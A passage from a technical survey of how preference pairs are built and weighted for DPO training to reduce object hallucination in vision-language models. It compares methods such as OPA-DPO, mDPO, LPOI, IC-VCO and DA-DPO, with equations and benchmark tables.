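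Next, the model writes descriptions of the altered photo sentence by sentence, and the detector checks the objects in each sentence. The researchers look for two descriptions that are identical up to some point and then differ in the next sentence. One of these sentences names only objects that the detector can find, and the other names at least one that it cannot. The model wrote both, so neither is likely to stand out by its style.

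Training also uses the altered photo, so a sentence describing the missing sink is false if the masking worked. This avoids the main weakness of BDHS and Re-Align, which is that a rejected response written from one view of a scene may be true of the photo used in training.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, HII-DPO reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's descriptions containing a hallucination from 52.7% to 4.0% on Object HalBench and from 35.5% to 13.5% on AMBER. Scores on four general tests changed little or rose. But SENTINEL, a 2025 method that builds the same kind of sentence-level pairs from ordinary photos, had already reached respective rates of 5.5% and 14.6%. Most of the improvement therefore seems achievable without removing any objects.

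The altered photos helped more on a benchmark that Yang and colleagues made in the same way from other photos. The untrained model mentioned the missing object in 68.6% of its descriptions. SENTINEL reduced this to 38.8% and HII-DPO to 18.8%.

HII-DPO is sensitive to its settings. Masking each object only once, which can leave traces of it in the photo, raised the Object HalBench figure from 4.0% to 9.2%. Changing the detector's confidence threshold from 0.35 to 0.45 raised it to 9.3%. Both increases are larger than HII-DPO's lead over SENTINEL. The method also covers only the 80 object types in MSCOCO. It cannot produce a pair about the number of planes, because the detector checks only whether an object is present.

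### Correcting or ranking ordinary answers

RLHF-V, from 2023, is a dataset of answers that people corrected. In its first version, a model called Muffin wrote the original answers, and annotators rewrote only the parts that were wrong. The corrected answer became the chosen response, and the original became the rejected one. Training gave extra weight to the corrected words. HA-DPO, from the same year, used GPT-4 instead of human annotators.

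Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.6-7B on 5,000 pairs from each of three datasets. Training on RLHF-V gave the best MMHal-Bench-V score, 3.35, compared with 3.00 for VLFeedback and 2.93 for POVID, but it reduced the LLaVA-Bench score from 80.9 to 72.1, while the other two raised it slightly. The model trained on RLHF-V also mentioned fewer real objects, so part of the reduction in hallucination may have come from mentioning less overall. They used an updated version of RLHF-V, whose answers came from Muffin and various other sources, so many of the errors were probably not ones that LLaVA 1.6-7B would make.

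RLAIF-V and CSR do not use corrections. In CSR, the model scores its own answers. Xing and colleagues found that after three rounds of CSR, LLaVA-1.5 7B had gained 4.2 points on LLaVA-Bench, but its scores had fallen slightly on all three versions of POPE. The model may fail to detect its own hallucinations.

RLAIF-V uses a stronger open model as the judge. It breaks the judgement into smaller tasks, scores each one and adds up the results. The answer with fewer errors becomes the chosen response. Because one model wrote both answers, the model being trained is less able to tell them apart by style. But both may contain the same error. Suppose the planes in an image are white and there aren't six of them. If one answer says "six white planes" and the other says "six red planes", the pair teaches the model about colour but doesn't correct the count.

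### Responses the model would hardly produce

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* presents an argument for using on-policy data, and a method called OPA-DPO. It counts a response as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability, even if someone else wrote it. The argument starts from the older goal behind DPO and its penalty for drifting from the reference model, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

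$$
D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}
$$

Suppose the policy is to give a corrected answer a probability of 0.1. The answer's term in the sum is 0.92 if the reference model gives it a probability of 10⁻⁵, and 4.4 if the reference probability is 10⁻²⁰. The term grows without limit as the reference probability approaches zero. The paper concludes that the policy can never learn a chosen response that the reference model would not produce, but this is strictly true only at a reference probability of zero, which language models do not assign in practice. At realistic probabilities, the response is hard to learn but not impossible.

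The DPO weight leads to a similar problem. Suppose early training raises a chosen response's log-probability from −60 to −20. That adds 40 nats to the margin, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the pair's weight falls to 0.018. But a log-probability of −20 is a chance of about two in a billion, so the model still almost never gives this response. DPO has nearly stopped learning from the pair before the pair has affected what the model writes.

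This reasoning applies to chosen responses. The paper's simpler objection to edited rejected responses is that their errors are not the model's own, so making them less probable may not reduce the errors the model does make. The evidence for this is mixed. Wadhawan and colleagues got better results from closely edited answers than from pairs of the model's own answers, although many of those pairs were nearly identical. In Cai and colleagues' programming experiments, using the policy's own wrong programs as rejected answers gave worse results than using no rejected answers.

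OPA-DPO has four steps:

1. The model answers questions about images, with enough randomness in the sampling to bring out its typical errors.
2. GPT-4V rates each sentence for hallucination and corrects the wrong ones with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected answers, together with reference answers to the same questions, makes both more probable. The resulting model becomes the reference model for DPO.
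4. DPO trains the model to prefer the corrected and reference answers to its original ones. The loss gives different weights to sentences according to GPT-4V's ratings. It also has a term that compares the intact image with a damaged one and another that keeps the chosen responses from losing probability.

Researchers tested the method on LLaVA-1.5 with 4,800 examples. The table gives the results for the 7B model. The hallucination columns show the share of responses with a hallucination, and the AMBER coverage column shows the share of annotated objects that the model mentioned.

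| Training | Pairs or examples | AMBER hallucination | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| POVID | 17,000 | 34.3% | 51.3% | 50.7% |
| HA-DPO | 6,000 | 35.6% | 52.1% | 54.0% |
| RLAIF-V | 16,000 | 16.2% | 50.4% | 16.0% |
| OPA-DPO, fine-tuning step only | 4,800 | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
| OPA-DPO without the fine-tuning step | 4,800 | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
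| OPA-DPO | 4,800 | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |

RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO did far better than POVID. They are the two datasets that use the model's own answers as rejected responses and in which a judge can reliably tell the rejected responses from the chosen ones. HA-DPO also starts from the model's answers, but it hardly helped. The paper's explanation is that the model would rarely produce HA-DPO's corrected answers.

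The fine-tuning step clearly helps, but the 7B model's results do not show that it makes DPO more effective. On AMBER, fine-tuning alone reduced hallucination by 11.5 points, DPO alone by 12.1 and the two together by 23.1, about the sum of their separate effects. The 13B model's results are better evidence that fine-tuning makes DPO more effective. DPO reduced hallucination by 4.3 points without fine-tuning, from 31.8% to 27.5%, and by 8.6 points after it, from 21.4% to 12.8%.

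Measurements on 200 heavily corrected answers also support part of the argument. DPO without fine-tuning left the answers' average log-probability per token almost unchanged. Using both steps raised it considerably, and fine-tuning accounted for most of the model's shift from its starting point.

Some of the improvement comes from more cautious answers. The 7B model's coverage fell by 3.7 points, and it answered "yes" less often on the hardest version of POPE, where its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. The low number of examples is also a little misleading, because the reference answers came from RLAIF-V, where they had already been chosen as the better of two.

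Results from different papers are hard to compare. Yang and colleagues also tested POVID and HA-DPO on LLaVA-1.5 7B and found that POVID reduced the share of hallucinated descriptions on Object HalBench to 33.4% and HA-DPO reduced it to 37.0%. The table lists 50.7% and 54.0%, although the untrained model scored about the same in both papers. Small differences between methods are therefore meaningful only within a single set of tests, and even the conclusion that POVID barely helps depends on who ran the tests.

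### Making pairs during training

DPO normally uses a fixed set of pairs, called offline data, so even when the rejected responses are the model's own answers, by the end of training they may contain errors it no longer makes. In online DPO, the current model writes two new answers to each prompt and a judge picks the better one, so the model's current errors become the rejected responses.

Amirloo and colleagues compared training LLaVA 1.6-7B on stored pairs with training it on new ones, using LLaVA 1.6-34B as the online judge. They also tried a mixture in which each training example was equally likely to be a stored pair or a new one. Before this training, the 7B model scored about 2.7 on MMHal-Bench-V and about 80 on LLaVA-Bench.

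| Source of prompts | Pairs | MMHal-Bench-V | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MMVet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | Stored | 3.07 | 88.1 | 78.6 | 40.6 |
| POVID | New | 2.94 | 86.5 | 82.6 | 43.3 |
| POVID | Mixed | 3.10 | 88.0 | 82.8 | 42.8 |
| RLHF-V | Stored | 3.26 | 83.9 | 70.6 | 37.2 |
| RLHF-V | New | 3.27 | 85.4 | 79.7 | 41.0 |
| RLHF-V | Mixed | 3.16 | 85.6 | 78.5 | 41.1 |

On POVID's prompts, the stored pairs were better against hallucination and the new pairs were better for general helpfulness. This makes sense because GPT-4V wrote a definite error into each stored pair, while two answers from the same model may both be accurate. The mixture kept most of both benefits. On RLHF-V's prompts, the new pairs matched the stored ones on MMHal-Bench-V and avoided most of the loss on LLaVA-Bench. The stored pairs had no clear advantage on these prompts, so mixing them in did not help.

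The judge's ability to pick the better answer also matters. When the 7B model judged its own answers on POVID's prompts, it scored 2.72 on MMHal-Bench-V after training, no better than before, compared with 2.94 when the 34B model was the judge. On pairs from three existing datasets, the 7B model had picked the right answer 79% to 93% of the time, and the 34B model 91% to 99%. Online BDHS needs no judge because it always treats the answer generated with the image hidden as the worse one, and it reached 2.99 with 5,000 prompts.

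Reinforcement learning goes further and scores every new answer. Amirloo and colleagues tried two algorithms, PPO and RLOO. RLOO samples four answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average of the other three. Answers below that average become less probable, so they act as rejected responses without being paired. PPO scored 3.09 on MMHal-Bench-V and RLOO 2.72, against 3.07 for offline DPO. Neither was reliably better than DPO, and models that earned higher rewards during training did not do better on the tests. These experiments date from 2024 and used a single 7B model, so they are weak evidence about how well online training can work for stronger models.

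A reward model trained on POVID identified the chosen response in 99% of held-out POVID pairs but in only 34% of RLHF-V pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that it had learned to favour the unaltered response, which is the chosen one in POVID but the rejected one in RLHF-V. When they used this reward model for reinforcement learning, the policy's answers collapsed. Training stayed stable with a reward model trained on VLFeedback, which ranks unaltered model answers. ByteDance's decision in 2025 to train its reward model on sampled answers instead of edited ones fits this result.

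## Pairing the answer with a wrong image

When the two sides of a pair are different answers, some feature of the wording may reveal which one is rejected. To prevent this, some researchers keep the answer and change the image. In the plane example, "There are four planes visible in the image" would appear twice, once with the right photo and once with a photo that does not show four planes. Training makes the answer more probable with the first photo than with the second. The two sides differ only in the image, since length, style and any tag are the same.

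### mDPO

The best-known version of this idea came out of an experiment with Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained one copy with DPO on 10,000 ranked pairs from VLFeedback, and another on the same pairs with all the images removed. The copy trained without images did about as well on MMHal-Bench, or slightly better, so the model had apparently learned little from the images. VLFeedback's answers vary in style, so the result may not hold for answers that are close edits of each other.

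mDPO adds an image loss to the ordinary DPO loss. Write $v$ for the right image, $v'$ for the wrong one, $q$ for the question and $c$ for the chosen response:

$$
L_{\text{img}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\,m_{\text{img}}),\qquad
m_{\text{img}}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid v,q)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c\mid v',q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid v',q)}
$$

A policy that ignored the image would give the answer the same probability with both photos. Its margin could not be above zero, provided the reference model gives the answer at least as high a probability with the right photo as with the wrong one.

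The third part of mDPO is an anchor, $-\log\sigma(R(c)-\delta)$, where $R(c)$ is the chosen response's implicit reward with the right image and $\delta$ is 0 by default. This term falls as the chosen response becomes more probable, which counters likelihood displacement. Unlike the penalty in DPO-Positive, which stops once the response is back at its starting probability, the anchor keeps pushing the probability up beyond that point, though more and more weakly.

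The table shows the results, with hallucination and coverage measured in the same way as for OPA-DPO.

| Model and training | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench hallucination | AMBER hallucination | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B, none | 2.11 | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| Bunny 3B, DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| Bunny 3B, mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, none | 2.19 | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
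| LLaVA-1.5 7B, DPO | 2.14 | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

Bunny's lower coverage suggests that part of its improvement came from including less in its answers, but LLaVA's coverage did not fall below its starting point. Bunny improved most on questions with a false premise about the image, where its score rose from 0.83 to 4.17 out of 6 (DPO reached 1.50). Those questions make up only about an eighth of MMHal-Bench.

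### How different the wrong image should be

Wang and colleagues also varied the rejected image while training Bunny. The top row below is their version without the image loss.

| Rejected image | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| None (DPO and anchor only) | 2.36 | 40.3% |
| A random other image | 2.81 | 40.7% |
| Crop of 0–20% | 2.96 | 27.0% |
| Crop of 20–50% | 2.92 | 33.7% |
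| Light augmentation | 2.82 | 32.3% |

It is unclear from the paper whether the crop keeps or removes up to 20% of the image. It probably keeps up to 20%, since the paper says the cropped image contains too little visual information. The augmentation comes from MoCo v2, a method for training vision encoders, and changes properties such as colour and sharpness while leaving the content mostly recognisable.

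Wang and colleagues conclude that random images are too easy to tell apart from the originals, while augmented images may not be clearly worse. A random photo of a kitchen looks nothing like the plane photo, so the model can reject it without counting anything. A slightly blurred photo of four planes still shows four planes, so using it as the wrong image in effect mislabels the pair. A crop that keeps most of the photo may also still show all four.

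How much the choice of wrong image matters depends on the test. On MMHal-Bench, random images gave three quarters of the improvement that the best crops gave, but on Object HalBench they gave none.

### Hidden objects and varied images

A random crop may miss the part of the image that matters. *LPOI* (Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim, 2025) uses an object detector to find an object mentioned in the answer or the question, then covers it up in stages. By default it makes a list of five images, in which the mask hides 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the box around the object. Another model then checks the fully masked image, and if the original answer still seems right, a different object is chosen.

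The loss trains the model to rank the images by how much of the object is visible:

$$
L_{\text{list}}=-\log\prod_{k=1}^{5}\frac{\exp(S_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{5}\exp(S_j)},\qquad
S_k=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c\mid v_k,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid v_k,q)}
$$

Here $v_1$ is the intact image and $v_5$ is the fully masked one. Each fraction is largest when the most complete of the remaining images has the highest score.

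LPOI reduced LLaVA-1.5 7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 49.7% to 24.3%, compared with 30.7% for mDPO on the same data. Both methods scored 2.40 on MMHal-Bench. With Idefics2-8B, increasing the list from three images to five lowered the Object HalBench rate from 7.3% to 5.3% but barely changed the MMHal-Bench score (2.86 to 2.88).

LPOI also draws a red circle around the masked area to direct the model's attention there. Since the circle marks the rejected images, the model could use it to identify them. The MMHal-Bench score still rose from 2.74 to 2.91 with the circle. It may have done no obvious harm because the model still had to rank the masked images against one another.

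MISP-DPO uses three rejected images that are wrong in different ways. In *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) converted photos and questions into CLIP vectors and computed how each candidate image differs from the right one. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents its input with a few active features, then broke each difference down into features such as object, colour or layout. The method favours images that differ greatly from the right one, whose differences the autoencoder reconstructs poorly, and whose features are unlike those of the images already picked. For a photo of a fruit cake, it found sandwiches, cakes with different decorations, and scenes where the cake was not the main subject.

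The loss is $\log\big(1+\sum_i e^{-\beta m_i}\big)$, where $m_i$ is the image margin against wrong image $i$. With only one wrong image, it is the same as mDPO's image loss. Before a correction for the sampling, each image's share of the gradient is proportional to $e^{-\beta m_i}$, so the loss concentrates on the image that currently has the smallest margin. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.5 and the margins are 2, 10 and 10, the first image gets 96% of the gradient.

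The table gives the share of MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination after training on about 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V, the dataset of human corrections.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 22.3% | 18.1% |
| DPO | 37.5% | 18.8% | 11.5% |
| mDPO | 49.8% | 21.3% | 14.9% |
| Three random images | 36.5% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| MISP-DPO | 32.3% | 13.5% | 11.5% |

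Each answer counts for about one percentage point on this test, so small differences mean little. With three rejected images chosen for their similarity to the correct one, the 3B model's result was 19.8%, worse than with random images, but the 7B model's was 12.5%, better than with random images. Three rejected images worked best, and using five lowered the HallusionBench score.

Plain DPO did better than mDPO on all three models here, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the corrected answers in RLHF-V stay close to the originals, so the text pairs already focus training on the visual error. Li and colleagues also ran mDPO with its original $\beta$ of 0.1 but their own method with 0.5.

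### The terms that do not cancel

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, objected that mDPO's image loss does not follow from the theory behind DPO. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, took up the objection. In that theory, the reward of an answer $y$ has two parts:

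$$
r(v,q,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid v,q)}+\beta\log Z(v,q),\qquad
Z(v,q)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid v,q)\,e^{r(v,q,y)/\beta}
$$

The $Z$ term is the one that cancels in ordinary DPO. When the images differ, it remains, and the exact loss is

$$
-\log\sigma(\beta\,m_{\text{img}}+b),\qquad b=\beta\log\frac{Z(v,q)}{Z(v',q)}
$$

mDPO leaves out $b$, which nobody can compute in practice because $Z$ sums over every possible answer. Liu and colleagues show the effect on the gradient. The pair's weight should be $\sigma(-\beta m_{\text{img}}-b)$, but mDPO uses $\sigma(-\beta m_{\text{img}})$. At a margin of zero, mDPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5, whereas the exact weight would be 0.12 if $b$ were 2 and 0.88 if it were −2. The omission changes how much each pair counts, but not the direction in which it pushes the model.

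The remedy in both papers is to write a second answer, $c'$, that is correct for the other image. Liu and colleagues train the model to prefer $c$ to $c'$ with the first image and $c'$ to $c$ with the second. Deng and colleagues' method, In-Context Visual Contrastive Optimization (IC-VCO), puts both images in one prompt and adds an instruction to respond based on the first or second image. With $q_1$ as the question that points to $v$, the main term is

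$$
L_{\text{multi}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c\mid v,v',q_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid v,v',q_1)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c'\mid v,v',q_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c'\mid v,v',q_1)}\right)
$$

Both answers now have the same prompt, so $Z$ cancels. A matching term points to $v'$ and swaps the answers. Each answer is therefore chosen once and rejected once, so a model that preferred "four planes" regardless of the photo would gain on one term and lose on the other. Because users normally supply one image, IC-VCO also trains on single images. When the model's two-image preferences are correct and more confident than its single-image ones, IC-VCO moves the single-image preferences towards them.

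To estimate how much the mismatch hurts performance in practice, Deng and colleagues compared DPO on pairs of answers with DPO on pairs of images. The version with pairs of images scored 1.97 points lower on one dataset and 0.56 lower on another. But this comparison also replaces a rejected answer with a rejected image, so the missing term may not explain the whole difference.

### Editing the image

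Deng and colleagues also object that retrieved or newly generated images usually differ from the original in background, lighting and style. The model can detect these differences without checking the fact in question, so they edited the original images instead. One model planned a small change, usually one that would make a false statement in the old rejected response true, and an image editor carried it out. For the plane photo, that could mean adding two planes to the same sky. The same model then rewrote the original answer to fit the edited image and checked the edit. This produced 19,453 pairs. The edited images averaged 94.7 in CLIP similarity to their originals, compared with 72.9 for newly generated images.

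The table gives average scores on five tests for two LLaVA models from 2024. Before training, they scored 59.1 and 62.5.

| Loss | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave 7B, generated images | Same model, edited images | LLaVA-OneVision 7B, generated images | Same model, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.3 | 60.4 | 65.0 | 66.1 |
| mDPO | 61.6 | 62.0 | 65.7 | 66.2 |
| SymMPO (Liu and colleagues) | 61.5 | 62.1 | 65.9 | 66.1 |
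| IC-VCO | 62.8 | 63.4 | 66.3 | 66.8 |

Edited images improved scores with every loss, but by at most 1.2 points. Reward accuracy during training was lower with edited images, which confirms that the images were harder to tell apart. The anchor mattered more than the choice of images, as removing it from IC-VCO lowered LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave's score by 2.2 points.

The two images look almost the same, which makes these edits difficult, but a careful judge can still tell which one shows four planes. To keep both properties, *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) requires each edit to change only one object or attribute, make the old answer unambiguously false, and not depend on tiny details. Editing succeeded for 87% of 5,079 images and cost about 643 yuan, or roughly 0.15 yuan per usable image.

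Edits can also target the errors of the model being trained. In *DreamRealm*, Cui, Chai and colleagues (2026) collected a model's wrong answers, added more that it considered likely, and edited the images to make each wrong answer true. People then checked that every answer fitted only its own image. The training loss matches answers to images and images to answers, and includes ordinary fine-tuning on the correct pairs. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B. HallusionBench contains questions about charts, illusions and altered images, while MMVP gives credit only if the model is right about both of two similar-looking images.

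| Training data | HallusionBench | MMVP pairs | Object HalBench hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 63.3% | 30.3% |
| Random small edits | 70.8% | 69.3% | 8.0% |
| Edits based on the model's usual wrong answers | 74.7% | 74.0% | 13.3% |
| Those edits plus ones based on other likely errors | 80.0% | 74.7% | 8.7% |

Edits based on the model's own errors were clearly better on the first two tests, but random edits did best on Object HalBench. A close image is therefore more useful when it reflects a mistake the model actually makes, at least for questions about fine detail.

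### Why training still needs false answers

A wrong image cannot fully replace a rejected response, because the image loss does not include the false answer. Suppose training makes "four planes" 20 nats less probable with a photo of an empty sky and changes nothing else. The image margin is then 20, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the pair's weight has fallen to 0.12. But with the original photo, the model is as likely to answer "six planes" as before. The anchor has the same limit as supervised fine-tuning, since it only makes "four planes" more probable.

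Pesaran zadeh and colleagues tested this by removing the ordinary DPO loss from LPOI, which also removed the rejected answers. Before training, Idefics2-8B scored 2.62 on MMHal-Bench and had a hallucination rate of 6.3% on Object HalBench. Training with the full method improved these results to 2.74 and 5.7%, while training without the rejected answers worsened them to 2.56 and 7.7%. The test used one model trained on 5,000 pairs, but mDPO and MISP-DPO also keep a loss on rejected answers.

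Edited images make that text easier to supply. If an editor adds two planes to a photo, "There are six planes visible in the image" becomes the correct answer for the edited photo and a plausible wrong answer for the original.

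## Scoring pairs for difficulty, and filtering, weighting or ordering them

Every method of producing preference pairs makes some rejected responses much easier to recognise than others. Instead of rewriting the easy ones, a dataset builder can score every pair for difficulty and use the scores to weight, filter or order the pairs for training. Work on image-and-text models mostly favours pairs whose two responses are hard to tell apart, while several studies of text-only models found that DPO works better on easy pairs.

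### Two scores for each pair

Qiu and colleagues score pairs with two existing models and use the scores to set a separate $\beta$ for each pair. They tested this method, DA-DPO (difficulty-aware DPO), mainly on the BPO data, which contains 180,000 pairs by their count.

The scores are the CLIP gap and the reference model's log-probability gap, which they computed with LLaVA-1.5 7B. CLIP's vectors for an image and a text point in similar directions when the two match. With $f_v$, $f_c$ and $f_r$ as its vectors for the image, the chosen response and the rejected response, the two gaps are

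$$
g_1=\cos(f_c,f_v)-\cos(f_r,f_v),\qquad
g_2=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)
$$

A large positive gap marks an easy pair, while a negative gap means that the scorer favours the rejected response.

Cosines lie between −1 and 1, while log-probability gaps can reach tens of nats, so Qiu and colleagues put both on the same scale and then average them:

$$
\hat g_i=\Phi\Big(\frac{g_i-\mu_i}{s_i}\Big),\qquad
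b=1+\frac{a_1\hat g_1+a_2\hat g_2}{a_1+a_2}
$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $s_i$ are the gap's mean and standard deviation over the dataset. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns an average gap into 0.5 and a gap one standard deviation above average into 0.84. The weight $a_i$ is the scorer's accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher. The loss is the ordinary DPO loss with $b\beta$ in place of $\beta$. Since $b$ lies between 1 and 2, the easiest pairs get about twice the $\beta$ of the hardest. Without the added 1, $b$ could approach zero, which Qiu and colleagues feared would make training collapse.

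Suppose a pair's CLIP gap is one standard deviation above average and its log-probability gap is half a standard deviation below. The scaled gaps are 0.84 and 0.31. On BPO, the CLIP gap gets about 53% of the weight, so $b$ is 1.59. With a base $\beta$ of 0.2, the pair's $\beta$ is 0.32.

CLIP was better at scoring BPO's caption pairs, where it picked the chosen response 89% of the time, compared with 51% for LLaVA. LLaVA was better on pairs about specific questions, with 85% compared with CLIP's 59%. LLaVA wrote many of the rejected captions, which probably explains why it did no better than chance on the caption pairs, since models tend to assign high probability to their own text.

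CLIP accepts only 77 tokens of text, and Qiu and colleagues cut off the rest. If two long descriptions differ only after that point, their CLIP gap is zero even when one contains an obvious falsehood. But they estimate that scoring takes only 0.7 hours on one A100 graphics processor with CLIP and 40 hours with LLaVA, compared with 242 hours to train a separate reward model.

### What a larger β does to an easy pair

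At the start of training, Qiu and colleagues' method gives easy pairs more weight, although they describe it as giving them less. A pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to $b\beta\,\sigma(-b\beta m)$, where $m$ is the margin and $b$ multiplies the base $\beta$. The table compares an easy pair ($b=2$) with a hard one ($b=1$) at a base $\beta$ of 0.2.

| Margin (nats) | Push from the easy pair | Push from the hard pair |
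|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 4.4 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.024 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |

The two pushes are equal when $e^{0.2m}=1+\sqrt2$, which is a margin of about 4.4 nats. The easy pair pushes harder until then, but its push fades much faster afterward, and at 20 nats the hard pair pushes about 27 times as strongly. The larger $\beta$ therefore gives easy pairs a short, strong push, and hard pairs account for more of the later training.

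If a pair is mislabelled and the rejected response is actually correct, a competent scorer will score that response above the chosen one, making the gap negative. DA-DPO then treats the pair as one of the hardest, so it keeps its influence on training longest.

Qiu and colleagues held out a tenth of the BPO pairs and tracked the model's implicit rewards on them during training. With ordinary DPO, the gap in reward between chosen and rejected responses grew quickly for easy pairs and slowly for hard ones. DA-DPO slowed the growth for easy pairs. The curves show only that the model learns easy pairs sooner, not that it overfits, as Qiu and colleagues claim. Ordinary DPO also lowered the model's scores on tests of general ability, which is better evidence of harm.

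### How much the weighting helps

Their main comparison gives DA-DPO an advantage unrelated to difficulty. Ordinary DPO uses a $\beta$ of 0.1, the usual value in earlier work, while DA-DPO uses a base of 0.2, which they picked because it performed best. Since $b$ averages roughly 1.5, DA-DPO's average $\beta$ is about 0.3. They also tested ordinary DPO at higher values of $\beta$. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B. GQA tests visual reasoning, and SEED-Bench has 14,000 multiple-choice questions about images.

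| Training | AMBER hallucination | Object HalBench hallucination | POPE (F1) | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 54.7% | 85.8 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 35.7% | 43.3% | 84.3 | 45.3 | 57.7 |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 30.0% | 44.2% | 83.8 | 58.5 | 47.9 |
| DPO, β = 0.3 | 29.4% | 45.3% | 84.3 | 56.8 | 54.7 |
| DA-DPO, base β = 0.2 | 28.0% | 39.7% | 85.9 | 59.8 | 64.8 |

DA-DPO's reported improvement over ordinary DPO on AMBER shrinks from 7.7 points to 1.4 when ordinary DPO has a similar average $\beta$. The improvement on Object HalBench is still about 5 points. The largest difference is on SEED-Bench, where DA-DPO keeps almost all of the original model's ability and ordinary DPO loses at least 8 points. However, ordinary DPO's SEED-Bench score differs by 10 points between a $\beta$ of 0.1 and 0.2, so this test is sensitive to the training settings.

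The choice of scorers also matters more than Qiu and colleagues suggest. They report similar performance with different scoring models, but the AMBER rate ranged from 25.5% to 31.8%. Replacing both scorers with newer ones gave the best rate, while replacing only one gave a worse rate than the original scorers' 28.0%.

DA-DPO also beat ordinary DPO on AMBER when the pairs came from VLFeedback (29.7% against 34.5%) or from human comparisons (27.6% against 33.7%). Results were less encouraging for a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B. Trained on 50,000 BPO pairs with DA-DPO, it hallucinated in 42.3% of its AMBER descriptions, down from 48.8%, but it also mentioned fewer of the annotated objects (57.6%, down from 68.0%), and its POPE score fell from 88.6 to 80.6.

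An earlier method, *DAMA* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), also raises $\beta$ for easy pairs. It uses a language model to split each response into short statements that fit within CLIP's length limit. CLIP scores each statement against the image, and a softmax across both responses turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The difficulty score is the chosen response's total share minus the rejected one's, so it depends on length. If the chosen response has six statements, the rejected one has four, and all ten match the image equally well, the score is 0.2 rather than 0.

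DAMA also adjusts $\beta$ for each batch of 16 pairs, raising it when the batch's average reward gap is above the running average. Lu and colleagues tested the difficulty score and the batch adjustment separately by training LLaVA-1.5 7B on 22,000 pairs from RLAIF-V. Ordinary DPO reduced the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 52.3% to 21.7%. Adding the difficulty score for individual pairs lowered it to 17.5%. Adding the batch adjustment instead helped more, lowering it to 12.0%, and using both lowered it to 9.1%.

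### Which quarter of the pairs teaches best

Weighting by difficulty assumes that harder pairs are more useful. Qiu and colleagues tested this by sorting the BPO pairs by each score, dividing them into quarters and training LLaVA-1.5 7B on each quarter with ordinary DPO. Lower values in the table are better, except for the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on yes-or-no questions.

| Scorer and measure | Untrained | Hardest | Second-hardest | Second-easiest | Easiest |
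|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP: AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | 36.4% | 37.6% | 37.5% | 37.9% | 38.9% |
| CLIP: AMBER absent objects | 7.8% | 5.3% | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| CLIP: AMBER F1 | 74.7 | 86.8 | 86.2 | 85.7 | 85.6 |
| CLIP: Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucination | 54.7% | 41.3% | 43.0% | 51.0% | 52.7% |
| CLIP: Object HalBench absent objects | 15.9% | 10.8% | 9.7% | 10.8% | 12.9% |
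| CLIP: POPE F1 | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| LLaVA: AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | 36.4% | 35.4% | 32.3% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| LLaVA: AMBER absent objects | 7.8% | 4.9% | 4.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| LLaVA: AMBER F1 | 74.7 | 85.6 | 86.6 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| LLaVA: Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucination | 54.7% | 46.7% | 42.3% | 48.3% | 46.3% |
| LLaVA: Object HalBench absent objects | 15.9% | 11.8% | 9.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% |
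| LLaVA: POPE F1 | 85.8 | 85.7 | 85.8 | 86.5 | 86.3 |

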